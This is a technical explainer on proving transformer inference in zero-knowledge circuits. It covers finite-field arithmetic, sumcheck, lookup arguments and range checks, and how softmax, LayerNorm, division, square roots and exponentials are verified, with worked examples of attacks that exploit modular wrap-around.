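# Proving softmax, layer normalization and attention in zero-knowledge circuits

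## Why are softmax, layer normalization and attention hard to prove in a finite field?

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In machine learning, the statement is usually that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. Companies that sell access to language models tend to keep the weights (the numbers set during training) secret, so customers cannot rerun the model to check its output. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) notes that a provider can save money by answering with a smaller model than the one it advertises. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) considers a regulator who sends test prompts to a hosted model and needs to know that the answers came from it.

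Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, write the claim as an equation: the model's output on input x, minus the reported output y, is zero. Both x and y are public. The weights and every intermediate result of the run are part of the witness, the prover's secret values. The circuit is the set of equations that all these values must satisfy. The name comes from drawing each addition and multiplication as a gate. The prover also publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them. In *zkGPT* the prover makes this commitment once and reuses it for every user. A proof therefore ties an output to the committed weights, but whether those are the advertised model's weights has to be checked by other means.

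*Soundness* means that a cheating prover cannot convince the verifier of a false statement, except with negligible probability. *JSTprove* (2025), a paper on a proof system for model inference, lists it alongside completeness (an honest prover always succeeds) and zero-knowledge (the verifier learns nothing about the private inputs beyond the truth of the statement). Soundness guarantees only that the equations in the circuit hold. If the equations for softmax allow two different outputs for one input, a prover can prove either of them. The difficulty is finding equations that fully determine what a transformer computes and take little enough computation to prove millions of times.

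### The formulas

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, represents each token of text as a vector. An attention layer multiplies the matrix of these vectors by three weight matrices, which gives the queries Q, the keys K and the values V. It then computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of a query vector. The entries of Q·Kᵀ / √d are the attention scores, one row for each query. Softmax turns a row z of n scores into n positive attention weights that add up to one:

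softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

Ordinary software first subtracts the same number, here called the shift, from every score in the row. The shift is normally the largest score, so no exponential can exceed one and overflow. The attention weights stay the same because the shift cancels between numerator and denominator.

Layer normalization, or LayerNorm, rescales the vector x of a single token:

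LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + βᵢ

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the entries of x, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a learned gain and bias. Many recent models use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which has no mean and no bias:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n + ε)

| Formula | Additions and multiplications | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
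| Attention, outside softmax | both matrix products | division by √d |
| Softmax | subtracting the shift, adding the exponentials | row maximum, n exponentials, n divisions |
| LayerNorm | sums, squares, gain and bias | division by n, a square root, division by that root |
| RMSNorm | squares and their sum, gain | division by n, a square root, division by that root |

Dividing by √d and n is easier because the prover and verifier both know these constants and can absorb them into other constants. Everything else in the last column depends on secret values.

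Designers of earlier proof systems could mostly avoid these operations because they worked on image classifiers. In those networks, as Sun and colleagues note, softmax usually comes after the output layer, so a proof could leave it out. Batch normalization, the usual normalization in such networks, merges into the preceding layer before proving begins. A transformer, however, applies softmax in every layer, and its LayerNorm can't be merged this way because it computes the mean and variance from each input.

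### Arithmetic modulo 101

The values in the proof are elements of a finite field, the integers modulo a prime p. Addition and multiplication wrap around at p. If p is 101, for example, 60 + 60 is 19, because 120 − 101 = 19. Real systems use far larger primes, some 31 bits long and others about 256 bits.

Division exists in this field, but it doesn't give the quotient softmax needs. In the field, 7/3 is 36, the number that gives 7 when multiplied by 3, since 3 · 36 = 108 = 101 + 7. The real quotient is about 2.33, and softmax needs division that rounds it to 2. This distinction explains an apparent disagreement in the literature: Peng and colleagues list division among the operations of a circuit, while Qu and colleagues write that the fields support only addition and multiplication.

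Square roots are worse. Modulo 101, the number 5 has two square roots, 45 and 56, because 45² = 2025 = 20 · 101 + 5 and 56 is equivalent to −45. Neither is close to the real square root, about 2.236. The number 10 has no square root, because no integer squared leaves remainder 10 modulo 101. The exponential function has no counterpart, even a misleading one, because the field contains no e. Powers of an integer exist, but they do not always grow with the exponent. For example, 2⁶ is 64 modulo 101, while 2⁷ is 27.

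The underlying difficulty is that a finite field has no order. In the integers modulo 101, for example, 100 is the same element as −1, so there is no answer to whether 100 is larger than 1. For the same reason, field arithmetic alone can't establish which score in a row is the largest, or whether a result is close to the right one. A range check, which proves that a secret value lies between two known integers, restores order for small numbers. Suppose the prover shows that a, b and b − a all lie between 0 and 40. Then a ≤ b as ordinary integers, because if b were smaller, b − a would wrap around to a value between 61 and 100. Every comparison in a circuit relies on a check of this kind, and each check adds work to the proof.

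### Real numbers as field elements

Weights and scores are real numbers, so the prover multiplies each by a fixed factor, the scale, and rounds to an integer. *Scalable Zero-knowledge Proofs for Non-linear Functions in Machine Learning* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a power of two as the scale and encodes a negative number −a as p − a, where p is the field's prime, so that the field holds the signed integers from −(p−1)/2 to (p−1)/2. With p = 101 and scale 10, the number 0.5 becomes 5 and −0.6 becomes 95. Their product is 475, which is 71 modulo 101 and stands for −30. Both factors were scaled by 10, so dividing by 100 gives the correct answer, −0.30. But 2.5 times −1.2 becomes 25 · 89, which is 3 modulo 101 and gives 0.03 instead of −3, because the true scaled product, −300, does not fit between −50 and 50. The prime must therefore be large enough for such products to fit.

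The example also shows that multiplication changes the scale, from 10 to 100. The prover must bring each product back to a smaller scale by dividing and rounding, because otherwise the numbers would outgrow the field after a few layers. Field arithmetic has no such operation either. Bringing 0.5 · 0.5 back from 25 at scale 100 to scale 10 requires 25/10 rounded to an integer, 2 or 3, but the field quotient is 53. Even a plain matrix product therefore needs an operation outside the field. Negative numbers add a further problem, since dropping the last digits of p − a does not give the encoding of a shortened −a. Hao and colleagues solve this by proving the sign, negating the number if it is negative, shortening it, and then restoring the sign.

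### Sumcheck

Matrix products are easy to prove with sumcheck, an interactive protocol that reduces a claim about a large sum to a claim about a polynomial g at one random point. The sum adds up the values of g over all inputs of 0s and 1s. For example, suppose g(x, y) = 3xy + 2x + 1 modulo 101. Its values at the four such inputs are 1, 1, 3 and 6, and the prover claims that they total 11. The prover first sums over y alone and sends the resulting polynomial, 7x + 2. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, then draws a random x, say 20, where the polynomial equals 142, which is 41 modulo 101. Next the prover sends g(20, y) = 60y + 41, and the verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 41 and 0, add up to 41. The verifier then draws a random y, say 7, and checks that g(20, 7) is 57.

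A prover who lies about the total has to send a wrong polynomial in some round, and two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a check at a random point nearly always exposes the lie. For v variables of degree at most d, the lie goes undetected with probability at most vd/p, which is another reason to use a large prime. According to a 2020 explainer from ZKProof, a standards initiative, the verifier needs only v short rounds and one evaluation of g, while computing the sum directly takes 2ᵛ evaluations. Sumcheck hides nothing by itself, so proof systems combine it with commitments, which keep the prover's polynomials secret and let the prover supply the evaluation of g with a proof that it is correct.

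To apply this to a matrix, one numbers the rows and columns in binary and takes the unique polynomial, of degree at most one in each variable, that equals the matrix entries at inputs of 0s and 1s. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products along a row and a column. The verifier picks a random point instead of a particular entry, which reduces the claim to a single sum along the inner dimension. For an m×n matrix times an n×p matrix (p is here a dimension, not the prime), Sun and colleagues estimate the prover's work to be on the order of mn + np steps, which is less than the mnp steps that schoolbook multiplication takes to compute the product. No comparable saving exists for exponentials or square roots, so operations that are a small part of ordinary inference can account for most of the work of a proof.

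### Lookup arguments

A lookup argument proves that every entry of a secret list occurs in a public table. If the table lists the integers from 0 to t, the argument serves as a range check. If it lists a function's inputs paired with their outputs, the argument proves that the prover evaluated the function correctly, without needing a formula for it in the circuit. *SoK*, a survey of these arguments by Hafezi, Anthoine and colleagues, describes them as the standard substitute for operations that a proof system does not handle natively, such as comparisons and floating-point arithmetic.

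Several of the systems discussed here rest on one identity. Let the secret list be S and the table T, and let mᵢ be the number of times that the table entry Tᵢ occurs in S. If every entry of S is in the table, then the sum of 1/(X + Sᵢ) over the list equals the sum of mᵢ/(X + Tᵢ) over the table, for every X. With T = (0, 1, 2, 3) and S = (1, 3, 1), the counts are m = (0, 2, 0, 1) and the identity reads

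1/(X+1) + 1/(X+3) + 1/(X+1) = 0/X + 2/(X+1) + 0/(X+2) + 1/(X+3)

The fractions are field divisions, which are usually a problem but are the right operation here. The verifier tests the identity at one random point. For example, at X = 10, working modulo 101, 1/11 is 46 and 1/13 is 70, and both sides equal 61.

If the prover cheats with S = (1, 3, 5), where 5 is not in the table, the left side at X = 10 becomes 42. A prover who knew in advance that the verifier would pick 10 could choose the counts m = (0, 58, 0, 0), which make the right side 42 as well, and pass. So the prover has to commit to S and m before the verifier draws X. With the counts fixed beforehand, the two sides agree at no more than four values of X. In a field of 101 elements, that still gives a cheating prover too high a chance of passing, but in a field of realistic size the chance is negligible.

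The identity comes from a more familiar one, that two lists contain the same entries equally often exactly when the products of their factors (X + entry) are equal as polynomials. Taking the logarithmic derivative of both sides turns the products into sums. Hafezi and colleagues consider this the main attraction, because sums suit sumcheck and products are harder to verify. Papini and Haböck (2023), in *Improving logarithmic derivative lookups using GKR*, require the number of lookups to stay below the characteristic of the field, which for integers modulo p is p itself. Otherwise, in the small example, 101 copies of the illegal value 5 would contribute 101/(X + 5), which is zero, and the equation would not detect them. Sun and colleagues state the identity without this condition, but the omission is harmless because their field is far larger than any list they look up.

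### Why one table cannot hold softmax

Putting all of softmax into a lookup table is impractical because the table needs an entry for every possible combination of inputs. A table can work for a function of one short number, since a 16-bit input needs only 65,536 entries. Division with two 16-bit inputs needs 2³², or 4.3 billion, and a function of an arbitrary element of a 61-bit field needs about 2⁶¹, which Hao and colleagues call intolerable. In their protocol, N lookups in a table of T entries take T + 2N multiplications, so a table is worth using only if the prover makes more lookups than the table has entries.

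Softmax has too many possible inputs for a lookup table, because each attention weight depends on every score in its row. A short row of 32 scores, at 16 bits each, can take 2⁵¹² values. Rounding the scores to 4 bits, which is too coarse for a useful model, still leaves 2¹²⁸. Sun and colleagues give this as their reason for designing a separate protocol for attention. Their protocol looks up exponentials of single numbers and uses other equations to handle the dependence on the whole row.

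Better lookup arguments have raised the limit on table size for only some tables. Qu and colleagues need range checks over intervals that can exceed 2³², so they use Lasso, a lookup argument that splits a query to a large table into queries to much smaller ones. This works for range checks because the table, a list of the integers from 0 to t, has a regular structure. For large tables without such structure, Hafezi and colleagues find that existing arguments rely on preprocessing that requires too much computation to scale. The remaining option is to break the functions themselves into pieces that fit small tables, for instance by cutting a long input into short digits.

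### Simulating the functions bit by bit

Before lookups became the dominant method, proof systems computed these functions on individual bits, as a processor does. The best-known example is *Mystique* (Weng, Yang and colleagues, 2021), which keeps the matrix products in a prime field and converts the results into bits for the non-linear functions, which it evaluates as Boolean circuits made of logic gates. *Mystique* proved an inference of ResNet-101, an image classifier with 101 layers, in 28 minutes with a private model and in 5 minutes with a public one. The method was slow, but it reduced accuracy by only 0.02%.

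Hao and colleagues report that the conversion alone takes a number of multiplications that grows with the bit length of the prime, because the circuit has to reproduce addition modulo p from logic gates. After that, each exponential, division or reciprocal square root takes between 3,000 and 11,000 multiplication gates, and multiplications account for most of the prover's work in this family of proofs. They also report that the non-linear functions took about 8 minutes for one inference on ResNet-101, more than 80% of the total. That implies a total below 10 minutes, which matches neither of the times that Weng and colleagues report. The two papers probably describe different set-ups, but this does not affect the gate counts.

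At 3,000 to 11,000 gates each, exponentials are prohibitive for a transformer. One attention head reading 1,000 tokens, with each token attending to itself and the tokens before it, computes about 500,000 of them. That makes 1.5 to 5.5 billion multiplications for a single head in a single layer, before any division. Hao and colleagues attribute this overhead to converting values to bits and back, and their own protocols stay in the prime field throughout. Qu and colleagues object to simulating the computation at all. In *zkGPT*, the prover computes a quotient or a square root outside the circuit and supplies it as advice, and the circuit only checks it.

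## How can a circuit check a division or a square root without computing it?

The fraction 7/3 rounds to 2 because it lies between 1.5 and 2.5. Multiplying all three numbers by 6 turns this into a statement about integers, that 14 lies between 9 and 15. The circuit does the multiplications in field arithmetic and the comparison with range checks. The prover can supply the 2 as advice because the check doesn't depend on how it was computed. Qu and colleagues adapted the idea from earlier proof systems, one of which proves the bitwise operation XOR by taking the result as advice and looking it up in a table.

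### From rounding to inequalities

The integers in a circuit carry scales, so a division needs a correction factor. If every number has scale 10, then 0.7/0.3 becomes 7/3, but the result should be 23, which stands for 2.3. Qu and colleagues write the correction as a fraction C1/C2 of two public integers, here 10/1. The claim to prove is then z = round(C1·x / (C2·y)), which by the definition of rounding means

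z − 1/2 ≤ C1·x / (C2·y) < z + 1/2

Multiplying by 2·C2·y, which is positive if y is, removes all the fractions. Both sides are now integers, so "less than" is the same as "at most one less than":

C2·y·(2z − 1) ≤ 2·C1·x ≤ C2·y·(2z + 1) − 1

For 7/3 with C1 = C2 = 1, the answer z = 2 satisfies the relation, since 9 ≤ 14 ≤ 14. Both z = 3, which gives 15 ≤ 14 ≤ 20, and z = 1, which gives 3 ≤ 14 ≤ 8, fail. The intervals for successive values of z (3 to 8, 9 to 14, 15 to 20) have no gaps or overlaps, so exactly one z can be right. Ties must round up, so 5/2 gives 3.

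The square root works the same way. If z = round(√x), then z − 1/2 ≤ √x < z + 1/2, and doubling and squaring gives

(2z − 1)² ≤ 4x ≤ (2z + 1)² − 1

For x = 10, the check accepts z = 3 because 25 ≤ 40 ≤ 48 and rejects z = 4 because 49 ≤ 40 ≤ 80 is false. Squaring is guaranteed to preserve an inequality only when both sides are non-negative, but the check still rejects every negative z because the resulting interval is empty. For z = −3, the middle value would have to be at least 49 and at most 24.

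The relation fails at x = 0. Its left side is at least 1 for every integer z, so an honest prover cannot prove that the root of 0 is 0. A circuit therefore has to keep x above zero. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for transformer inference over a 31-bit field, does this by adding 1 to a sum of squares before taking its root. *Sable* is not zero-knowledge, since its proofs reveal some information about the intermediate values, but its treatment of rounding would work equally well in a system that hides them.

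### From inequalities to range checks

A field has no order, so to prove ℓ ≤ v ≤ r, Qu and colleagues show that v − ℓ and r − v both occur in a table of the integers from 0 to t, where t is the largest value of r − ℓ in the batch. For 7/3, the differences are 14 − 9 = 5 and 14 − 14 = 0. For the wrong answer z = 3, the first difference is −1, which is 100 modulo 101 and so is not in a table that ends at 5. A table longer than necessary does no harm, because the two differences always add up to r − ℓ, so if neither is negative, neither can exceed r − ℓ.

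The interval for a division contains 2·C2·y integers. All values in *zkGPT* have 16 bits, so t can reach about 2³³. For such large tables, Qu and colleagues use the lookup argument Lasso, and they give a formula for how many field elements its prover must commit to. By that formula, if a table of 2³² entries is split into two subtables, the prover commits to about six field elements per lookup, plus about 131,000 once for the whole batch.

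Division by a public power of two is cheaper, and circuits need it constantly, to bring products back to their scale. The claim z = round(x/2ᵏ) is equivalent to

0 ≤ x + 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 2ᵏ·z ≤ 2ᵏ − 1

For 13/4, the middle term is 15 − 4z, which lies between 0 and 3 only for z = 3. Because the interval now has a fixed length that a table can match exactly, one range check replaces two. Solberg keeps such a table for every k up to 24.

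### Answers that wrap around

The differences have to be small as integers, not merely as field elements. If the prover may supply any field element as z, wrong values can pass the check. Modulo 101, the advice z = 19 for 7/3 gives a lower bound of 3 · 37 = 111, which reduces to 10, and an upper bound of 3 · 39 − 1 = 116, which reduces to 15. The differences are 4 and 1, and both are in the table. The values 2, 19, 36, 53, 70 and 87 all pass. One of them, 36, is the quotient of 7 and 3 in the field, which softmax cannot use.

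A range check on z can exclude the wrong answers. If the prover must also show that z lies between 0 and 15, no product in the example exceeds 93, so none wraps around the prime and only z = 2 passes. A larger prime is not enough by itself, because each value of the first difference from 0 to 2·C2·y − 1 corresponds to exactly one z in the field, so the number of passing answers depends on the divisor and not on the prime. With the range check in place, a larger prime leaves room for longer numbers. With 16-bit values, the products in a single division stay below about 2⁵⁰, far below the 254-bit prime that *zkGPT* uses.

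Qu and colleagues describe a range proof for the committed weights and write that rescaling at each layer keeps later results within 16 bits. This holds for an honest prover, but a dishonest one may rescale incorrectly. Any z that no later lookup bounds needs its own range check, and the paper's description of a division as "a single range relation" omits this check.

Solberg does include it. Some of the models that *Sable* proves are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through a few of many sub-networks and the layer takes a weighted average of their outputs. Each weight w is 2¹⁴·q/Σ, rounded, where q is one sub-network's exponential and Σ is the total for the token. The circuit computes

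ρ = 2¹⁵·q + Σ − 2Σ·w

and checks that ρ and 2Σ − 1 − ρ both lie between 0 and 2²⁴ − 1. These are the two differences of the *zkGPT* relation, with C1 = 2¹⁴ and C2 = 1. Two more range checks place w between 0 and 2¹⁴. Since Σ is at most 2¹⁵, every term stays below about 2³⁰, and the prime is slightly below 2³¹.

The divisor needs a bound too. Multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it, so with y = −3 even an honest prover fails: 7/(−3) rounds to −2, and the relation becomes 15 ≤ 14 ≤ 8. The divisor also might not stand for a small integer. Modulo 101, y = 51 shrinks the interval to a single number, because its endpoints differ by 2 · 51 − 1 = 101, which is zero. With x = 32, the advice z = 14 then passes both checks and is within the limit of 15, although 32/51 rounds to 1. In a transformer, proving that y is positive takes little work. The divisor in softmax is a sum of exponentials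 from a table without negative entries, so it is positive as soon as one of them is. The divisor in LayerNorm is a square root, and the relation for square roots has no solution below 1.

### Variations on the same check

*zkGPT* rounds to the nearest integer, but some systems round down. Their circuits check that the remainder x − y·z lies between 0 and y − 1. *ZKBoost* (2026), which proves the training of XGBoost (a method that combines many decision trees), does this with seven comparisons and four multiplications per division. It needs this many partly because its numerators and divisors can be close to the size of the field, which requires an extra check against wrap-around. According to the paper, this extra check is sufficient for its range of values but not necessarily for division in general. In *ZKBoost* too, truncating by a fixed number of bits is simpler than division.

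Other systems changed how the checks reach the verifier. *ZKTorch* (2025), a compiler that turns models into proofs, combines the individual division checks of a whole tensor into one. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) avoids hidden range checks by having the prover publish every quotient and remainder for the verifier to read through. For the paper's transformer block, this public data takes 2.08 MB, and the verifier's work grows in proportion to its size. The method is suitable only where disclosing these intermediate results is acceptable.

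### Goldschmidt iteration

Hao and colleagues instead proved each step of Goldschmidt's division algorithm, which starts from a rough estimate of the divisor's reciprocal and improves it by multiplication. The algorithm was already common in secure multi-party computation, where several parties compute on data that none of them sees in full.

The algorithm needs its input between 1 and 2, so the circuit must first find the input's length in binary. The most-significant-bit protocol of Hao and colleagues does this, also using advice from the prover, who supplies the position k of the highest non-zero bit of the input x, along with 2ᵏ and 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1. One lookup confirms that these three values form a row of a table, which has only about 60 rows for a 61-bit prime. Two comparisons then confirm that x − 2ᵏ and 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 − x are not negative. In the table's last row, the upper bound 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 could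 exceed the largest number that the field encodes as positive, so that largest number replaces it.

To show that x is below a constant c, the prover splits x into digits of about 12 bits. One lookup per digit establishes whether it is smaller than the matching digit of c or equal to it, and a final lookup combines the results, starting from the highest digit. A cheating prover could again try to exploit wrap-around by supplying the digits of x + p, where p is the modulus. Modulo 101, for example, 5 and 106 are the same element, and 106 also fits into seven bits, so its digits recombine correctly. The comparison still fails, because x + p is never below a constant smaller than p.

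With these tools a reciprocal takes five steps. The example below computes 1/3 for inputs of up to four bits.

1. **Find the highest bit.** In binary, 3 is 11, so k = 1 and the table row is (1, 2, 3). The differences 3 − 2 and 3 − 3 are not negative. Had the prover supplied k = 0, the row would be (0, 1, 1) and the second difference would be −2.
2. **Normalize.** A lookup turns k into the factor that moves the highest bit to the front, here 4. The product 12, or 1100 in binary, stands for 1.5.
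3. **Approximate.** The leading bits of the normalized input select a row of a table that holds the two coefficients of a straight line. The line stays close to 1/x on a short interval, and evaluating it takes one multiplication and one truncation. Suppose the result is t = 0.65, where the true value is 0.6667.
4. **Iterate.** The circuit computes the relative error e = 1 − 1.5 · 0.65 = 0.025 and multiplies t by 1 + e, which gives 0.66625. Multiplying by 1 + e² gives 0.6666664. Each further factor squares the error again, and a truncation follows every product to bring it back to its scale.
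5. **Rescale.** Another lookup on k supplies the power of two that undoes the normalization, which leaves 0.3333332.

The fourth step of the printed protocol omits the factor t from the product. Without t, the result would be close to 1 for every normalized input, so this is presumably a mistake in the write-up.

The method's name is slightly misleading for the parameters that Hao and colleagues use, which are 0 iterations for division and 1 for the reciprocal square root. Division needs no iterations because the table's lines are already accurate enough. Each line covers an interval of length 1/32, and a best-fitting line on such an interval misses 1/x by at most about 0.00012. The numbers have 12 fractional bits, so this error is at most about half their smallest step, which is about 0.00024.

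### Counting the checks

| Method | Checks |
|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, quotient | two range checks of up to 33 bits, and one on the quotient if nothing else bounds it |
| Solberg, quotient | two range checks on the remainder, two on the quotient |
| *ZKBoost*, quotient | seven comparisons, four products |
| Hao and colleagues, reciprocal without iteration | one highest-bit proof, one split into digits, three lookups, at least three truncations and four products |

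The rows use different units, but the first and last can both be counted in multiplications. In the protocols of Hao and colleagues, a lookup takes 2 multiplications in a large batch, a five-digit truncation takes 10, and finding the highest bit takes 26. A reciprocal takes roughly 80 multiplications without iteration, and each iteration adds 22. With the same lookups, the advice relation would need to look up three digits for each of its two differences and two digits for the quotient, and compute one product, for a total of about 17 multiplications. Both totals are small compared with the thousands of gates that a Boolean circuit needs.

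The advice relation accepts only the correctly rounded quotient, while the step-by-step proof accepts only the output of one particular algorithm, whose truncations can leave the last digit off by one or more. That algorithm also converts its result back to the common scale, which loses precision when the divisor is large. With 12 fractional bits, 1/1,000 becomes 4/4,096, an error of more than 2%.

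### When a reciprocal is still the better choice

Softmax divides every entry of a row by the same row sum. The circuit can therefore prove the reciprocal of that sum once and then use only a product and a truncation for each entry, which takes less work than a separate division. The reciprocal doesn't have to be computed by iteration, because the prover can supply it as advice and prove it with the same inequality. Qu and colleagues instead avoid the repeated divisions by merging the division with the multiplication that follows it. Iteration remains the natural choice if the deployed model computes reciprocals by Goldschmidt's method and the proof has to match it bit for bit.

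A small field is a stronger reason to use a reciprocal. In *Sable* a row sum can reach 2³⁰, and the prime is just under 2³¹. The upper bound in the division relation contains y·(2z + 1), which exceeds the prime for the largest row sums even at z = 1. Solberg therefore normalizes the row sum as Hao and colleagues do, but keeps only its leading 16 bits and looks up their reciprocal in a table of 32,768 entries, so the circuit doesn't have to evaluate a line or iterate. The circuit multiplies each output by the table entry and applies the power of two at the end, so a large row sum does not reduce accuracy the way it does at a fixed scale. Dropping the lower bits changes the divisor by less than one part in 32,768. Each output value takes six lookups, plus a few per row.

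The same method works for reciprocal square roots, except that the power of two used for normalization must have an even exponent, so that its square root is also a power of two and the circuit can undo the normalization exactly. The leading part must therefore range over a factor of four instead of two, and the table grows to 49,152 entries.

Small fields make wrap-around a practical danger here. Solberg gives the example of a sum of squares equal to 130,050. Multiplied by 2¹⁴, it exceeds the prime by 32,767, so it wraps around to that value, which is an acceptable leading part. A prover could thus treat the sum as about 2 and obtain a reciprocal root about 255 times too large. An additional range check prevents this by requiring the sum to be below 2¹⁶ whenever the circuit shifts it to the left. During development, the rounding of matrix products had a related gap, and a randomized search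 found values that exploited it before Solberg added the missing bound. The paper now lists a maximum for every term of every equation and uses these to prove that each operation has exactly one acceptable output.

Systems that hide the weights also use tables. According to Solberg, Anthropic's *FlashProve* (2026) replaces the model's non-linear steps with tables over a 64-bit field, and its proofs are zero-knowledge. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds inference from reusable operators, each with its own proof. Its proofs are non-interactive, so a verifier can check them at any time. The protocols of Hao and colleagues need a particular verifier to take part while the prover works, so a provider can't use them to publish a single proof for everyone.

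## How is an exponential proved with small tables?

A circuit can check a quotient by multiplying and a square root by squaring, but no field operation undoes an exponential. Proof systems therefore mostly use lookup tables. In softmax, the exponent is a score minus the shift, so it is zero or negative when the shift is the largest score in the row. Below, x is the shift minus the score, and the prover must show that an integer represents e⁻ˣ at the output scale.

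### One table for 16-bit inputs

In *zkGPT*, Qu and colleagues use a single table that pairs each possible input with its rounded exponential, so an exponential takes one lookup. The constraint as printed applies exp to the row maximum minus the score, but the table must hold e⁻ˣ, not eˣ, or the lowest scores would get the largest attention weights. For 16-bit values the table has 65,536 entries, and every layer can share it.

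The lookup also restricts x to non-negative values of at most 16 bits, because the prover cannot prove an exponential for an x that is not in the table. An honest prover therefore needs a scale at which the largest difference between two scores in the same row fits in 16 bits. If that difference is 100, the input has steps of about 0.0015, and rounding x to the nearest step changes e⁻ˣ by up to 0.08%. Halving this error takes one more bit, which doubles the table. At 24 bits, the table has 16.8 million entries.

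Lasso, the lookup argument in *zkGPT*, can split the large tables for range checks, but the exponential table lacks their regular structure. For that table, the prover's work is proportional to the number of entries plus the number of lookups. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) also depends on structure. It cuts a 64-bit table index into chunks and never stores the whole table, which works if the table's polynomial splits into factors that depend on separate chunks. A table of exact exponentials would split this way, but a rounded table does not, because the product of two rounded values usually differs from the rounded product of the exact values. Digit decomposition does the splitting in the circuit instead of the lookup argument, and the circuit can define the answer as the product of the rounded values.

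### Splitting the input into digits

The method rests on the rule exp(a + b) = exp(a) · exp(b). Take x = 37/16, which is the integer 37 at scale 16. In base 16, 37 is 2 · 16 + 5, so its digits are 2 and 5. The high digit stands for 2 and the low digit for 5/16, which gives

e^(−37/16) = e⁻² · e^(−5/16)

At scale 256, the two factors round to 35 and 187. Their product is 6,545 at scale 65,536, or about 0.0999, compared with the true value of 0.0990. A single table for 8-bit inputs would have 256 entries, while splitting the input into two digits requires two tables of 16 entries each. The table for the high digit begins 256, 94, 35, 13, 5, 2, 1, and its other nine entries are 0. The table for the low digit falls from 256 to 100.

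The circuit makes three checks:

1. The digits recombine to the input: 16 · 2 + 5 = 37.
2. Each digit and its factor form a row of that digit's table: (2, 35) in one and (5, 187) in the other.
3. The factors multiply to the output: 35 · 187 = 6,545.

Without the recombination check, the prover could prove the exponential of a different number. The tables also keep the digits small. The digits 1 and 21 also recombine to 37, but the table ends at 15, so the prover can't use 21. *VeriLoRA* (2025), which proves the fine-tuning of language models, uses a separate protocol for each check: sumcheck for the recombination, a lookup argument for each digit and a product protocol for the factors.

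The lookup has to confirm whole rows. If it checked the columns separately, a prover could pair the digit 5 with the factor 256, which belongs to the digit 0. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a system for proving how well a committed model performs on an auditor's test data, combines each pair into one number, the digit plus r times the factor, where r is a random number from the verifier. With r = 1,000, the row (5, 187) becomes 187,005. The forged pair (5, 256) becomes 256,005, which no row of the table produces. A forged pair can match a row for a few values of r, but in the system's 255-bit field the chance of this is below 2⁻²²⁰ for any table in the proof. The verifier also recomputes every table, because a prover who could choose the table could substitute a different function.

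With k digits in base b, the tables have k · b entries in total instead of bᵏ. Hao and colleagues use the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 and split inputs of up to 60 bits into 12-bit digits. They therefore need five tables of 4,096 entries each, or 20,480 entries in total, instead of one table with 2⁶⁰ entries. However, each exponential takes five lookups and four multiplications instead of one lookup.

### Digits that recombine to the wrong number

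Hao and colleagues point out that the digits of x + p also pass the recombination check, because the check is done modulo p. For example, two base-16 digits can form any number up to 255, and three of those numbers are equivalent to 37 modulo 101: 37 (digits 2 and 5), 138 (digits 8 and 10) and 239 (digits 14 and 15). All of these digits are in the tables. But the high table's entry for 8 is 0, so the prover can use 138 to prove an exponential of 0 where the honest result is 0.0999. The token then gets zero weight in its attention row. The attack can only lower an exponential, because adding p makes x larger.

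The number of false decompositions depends on how far the digits' range extends beyond p. For the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, six 12-bit digits would cover 72 bits and give every field element about 2,000 decompositions. With exactly 61 bits, only zero would be ambiguous, because setting every bit to one gives p, which equals zero in the field. This would still be serious, because the highest score in a row has x = 0, and a prover could change its exponential from 1 to 0.

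The general remedy is to prove that the number formed by the digits is below p. The circuit can't compare x with p directly, since x and x + p are the same field element, but it can compare their digits, which are small integers. In base 16, the modulus 101 has the digits (6, 5). The correct digits (2, 5) pass because 2 is less than 6, while (8, 10) and (14, 15) fail. If the high digits are equal, the circuit compares the low digits, so (6, 5), the false decomposition of zero, also fails because 5 is not less than 5.

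This comparison takes k + 1 lookups for k digits, and it is also used to find a number's highest bit. The last lookup combines two yes-or-no answers per digit. Its table has 3ᵏ rows rather than 4ᵏ because a digit can't be both smaller than the matching digit of p and equal to it. Hao and colleagues warn that including the impossible rows could let a prover cheat.

The exponential protocol avoids the comparison by limiting the total length of the digits. Since x is not negative, it is at most (p − 1)/2, so the digits together can be one bit shorter than p. Modulo 101, a seven-bit number, the high digit then has only two bits, so the digits can represent at most 63, and 138 no longer fits. In a field of 254 or 255 bits, a few short digits always represent a number far below p, so the problem does not arise.

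Restricting the digits does not always prove that x is non-negative. Modulo 101, the non-negative numbers are 0 to 50, but the digits can represent numbers up to 63, so −40, which the field encodes as 61, would pass as positive. Hao and colleagues require a non-negative input from the start. For their prime p, the largest 60-bit number, 2⁶⁰ − 1, equals (p − 1)/2, which is also the largest number that counts as non-negative.

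### Truncation between factors

Multiplying the factors also multiplies their scales. In the example, the output 6,545 has scale 65,536. Truncating it to scale 256 drops the remainder and leaves 25, which represents 0.0977. A product of many factors needs such truncations at intermediate steps.

The protocol of Hao and colleagues truncates after every product. Because the factors are never negative, the circuit can skip the sign test, which reduces a truncation from 24 multiplications to 10. Hao and colleagues add that the circuit can delay truncation until the product is about to exceed the field. At their settings each factor is at most 2¹², so the product of all five is at most 2⁶⁰, one more than the largest number the field encodes as positive. The product reaches 2⁶⁰ only if all five factors are 2¹², which happens at x = 0. When the shift is the row maximum, every row contains such an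 input, so the circuit cannot leave all truncation to the end. It can truncate after the fourth factor and again after the fifth, which makes two truncations instead of four.

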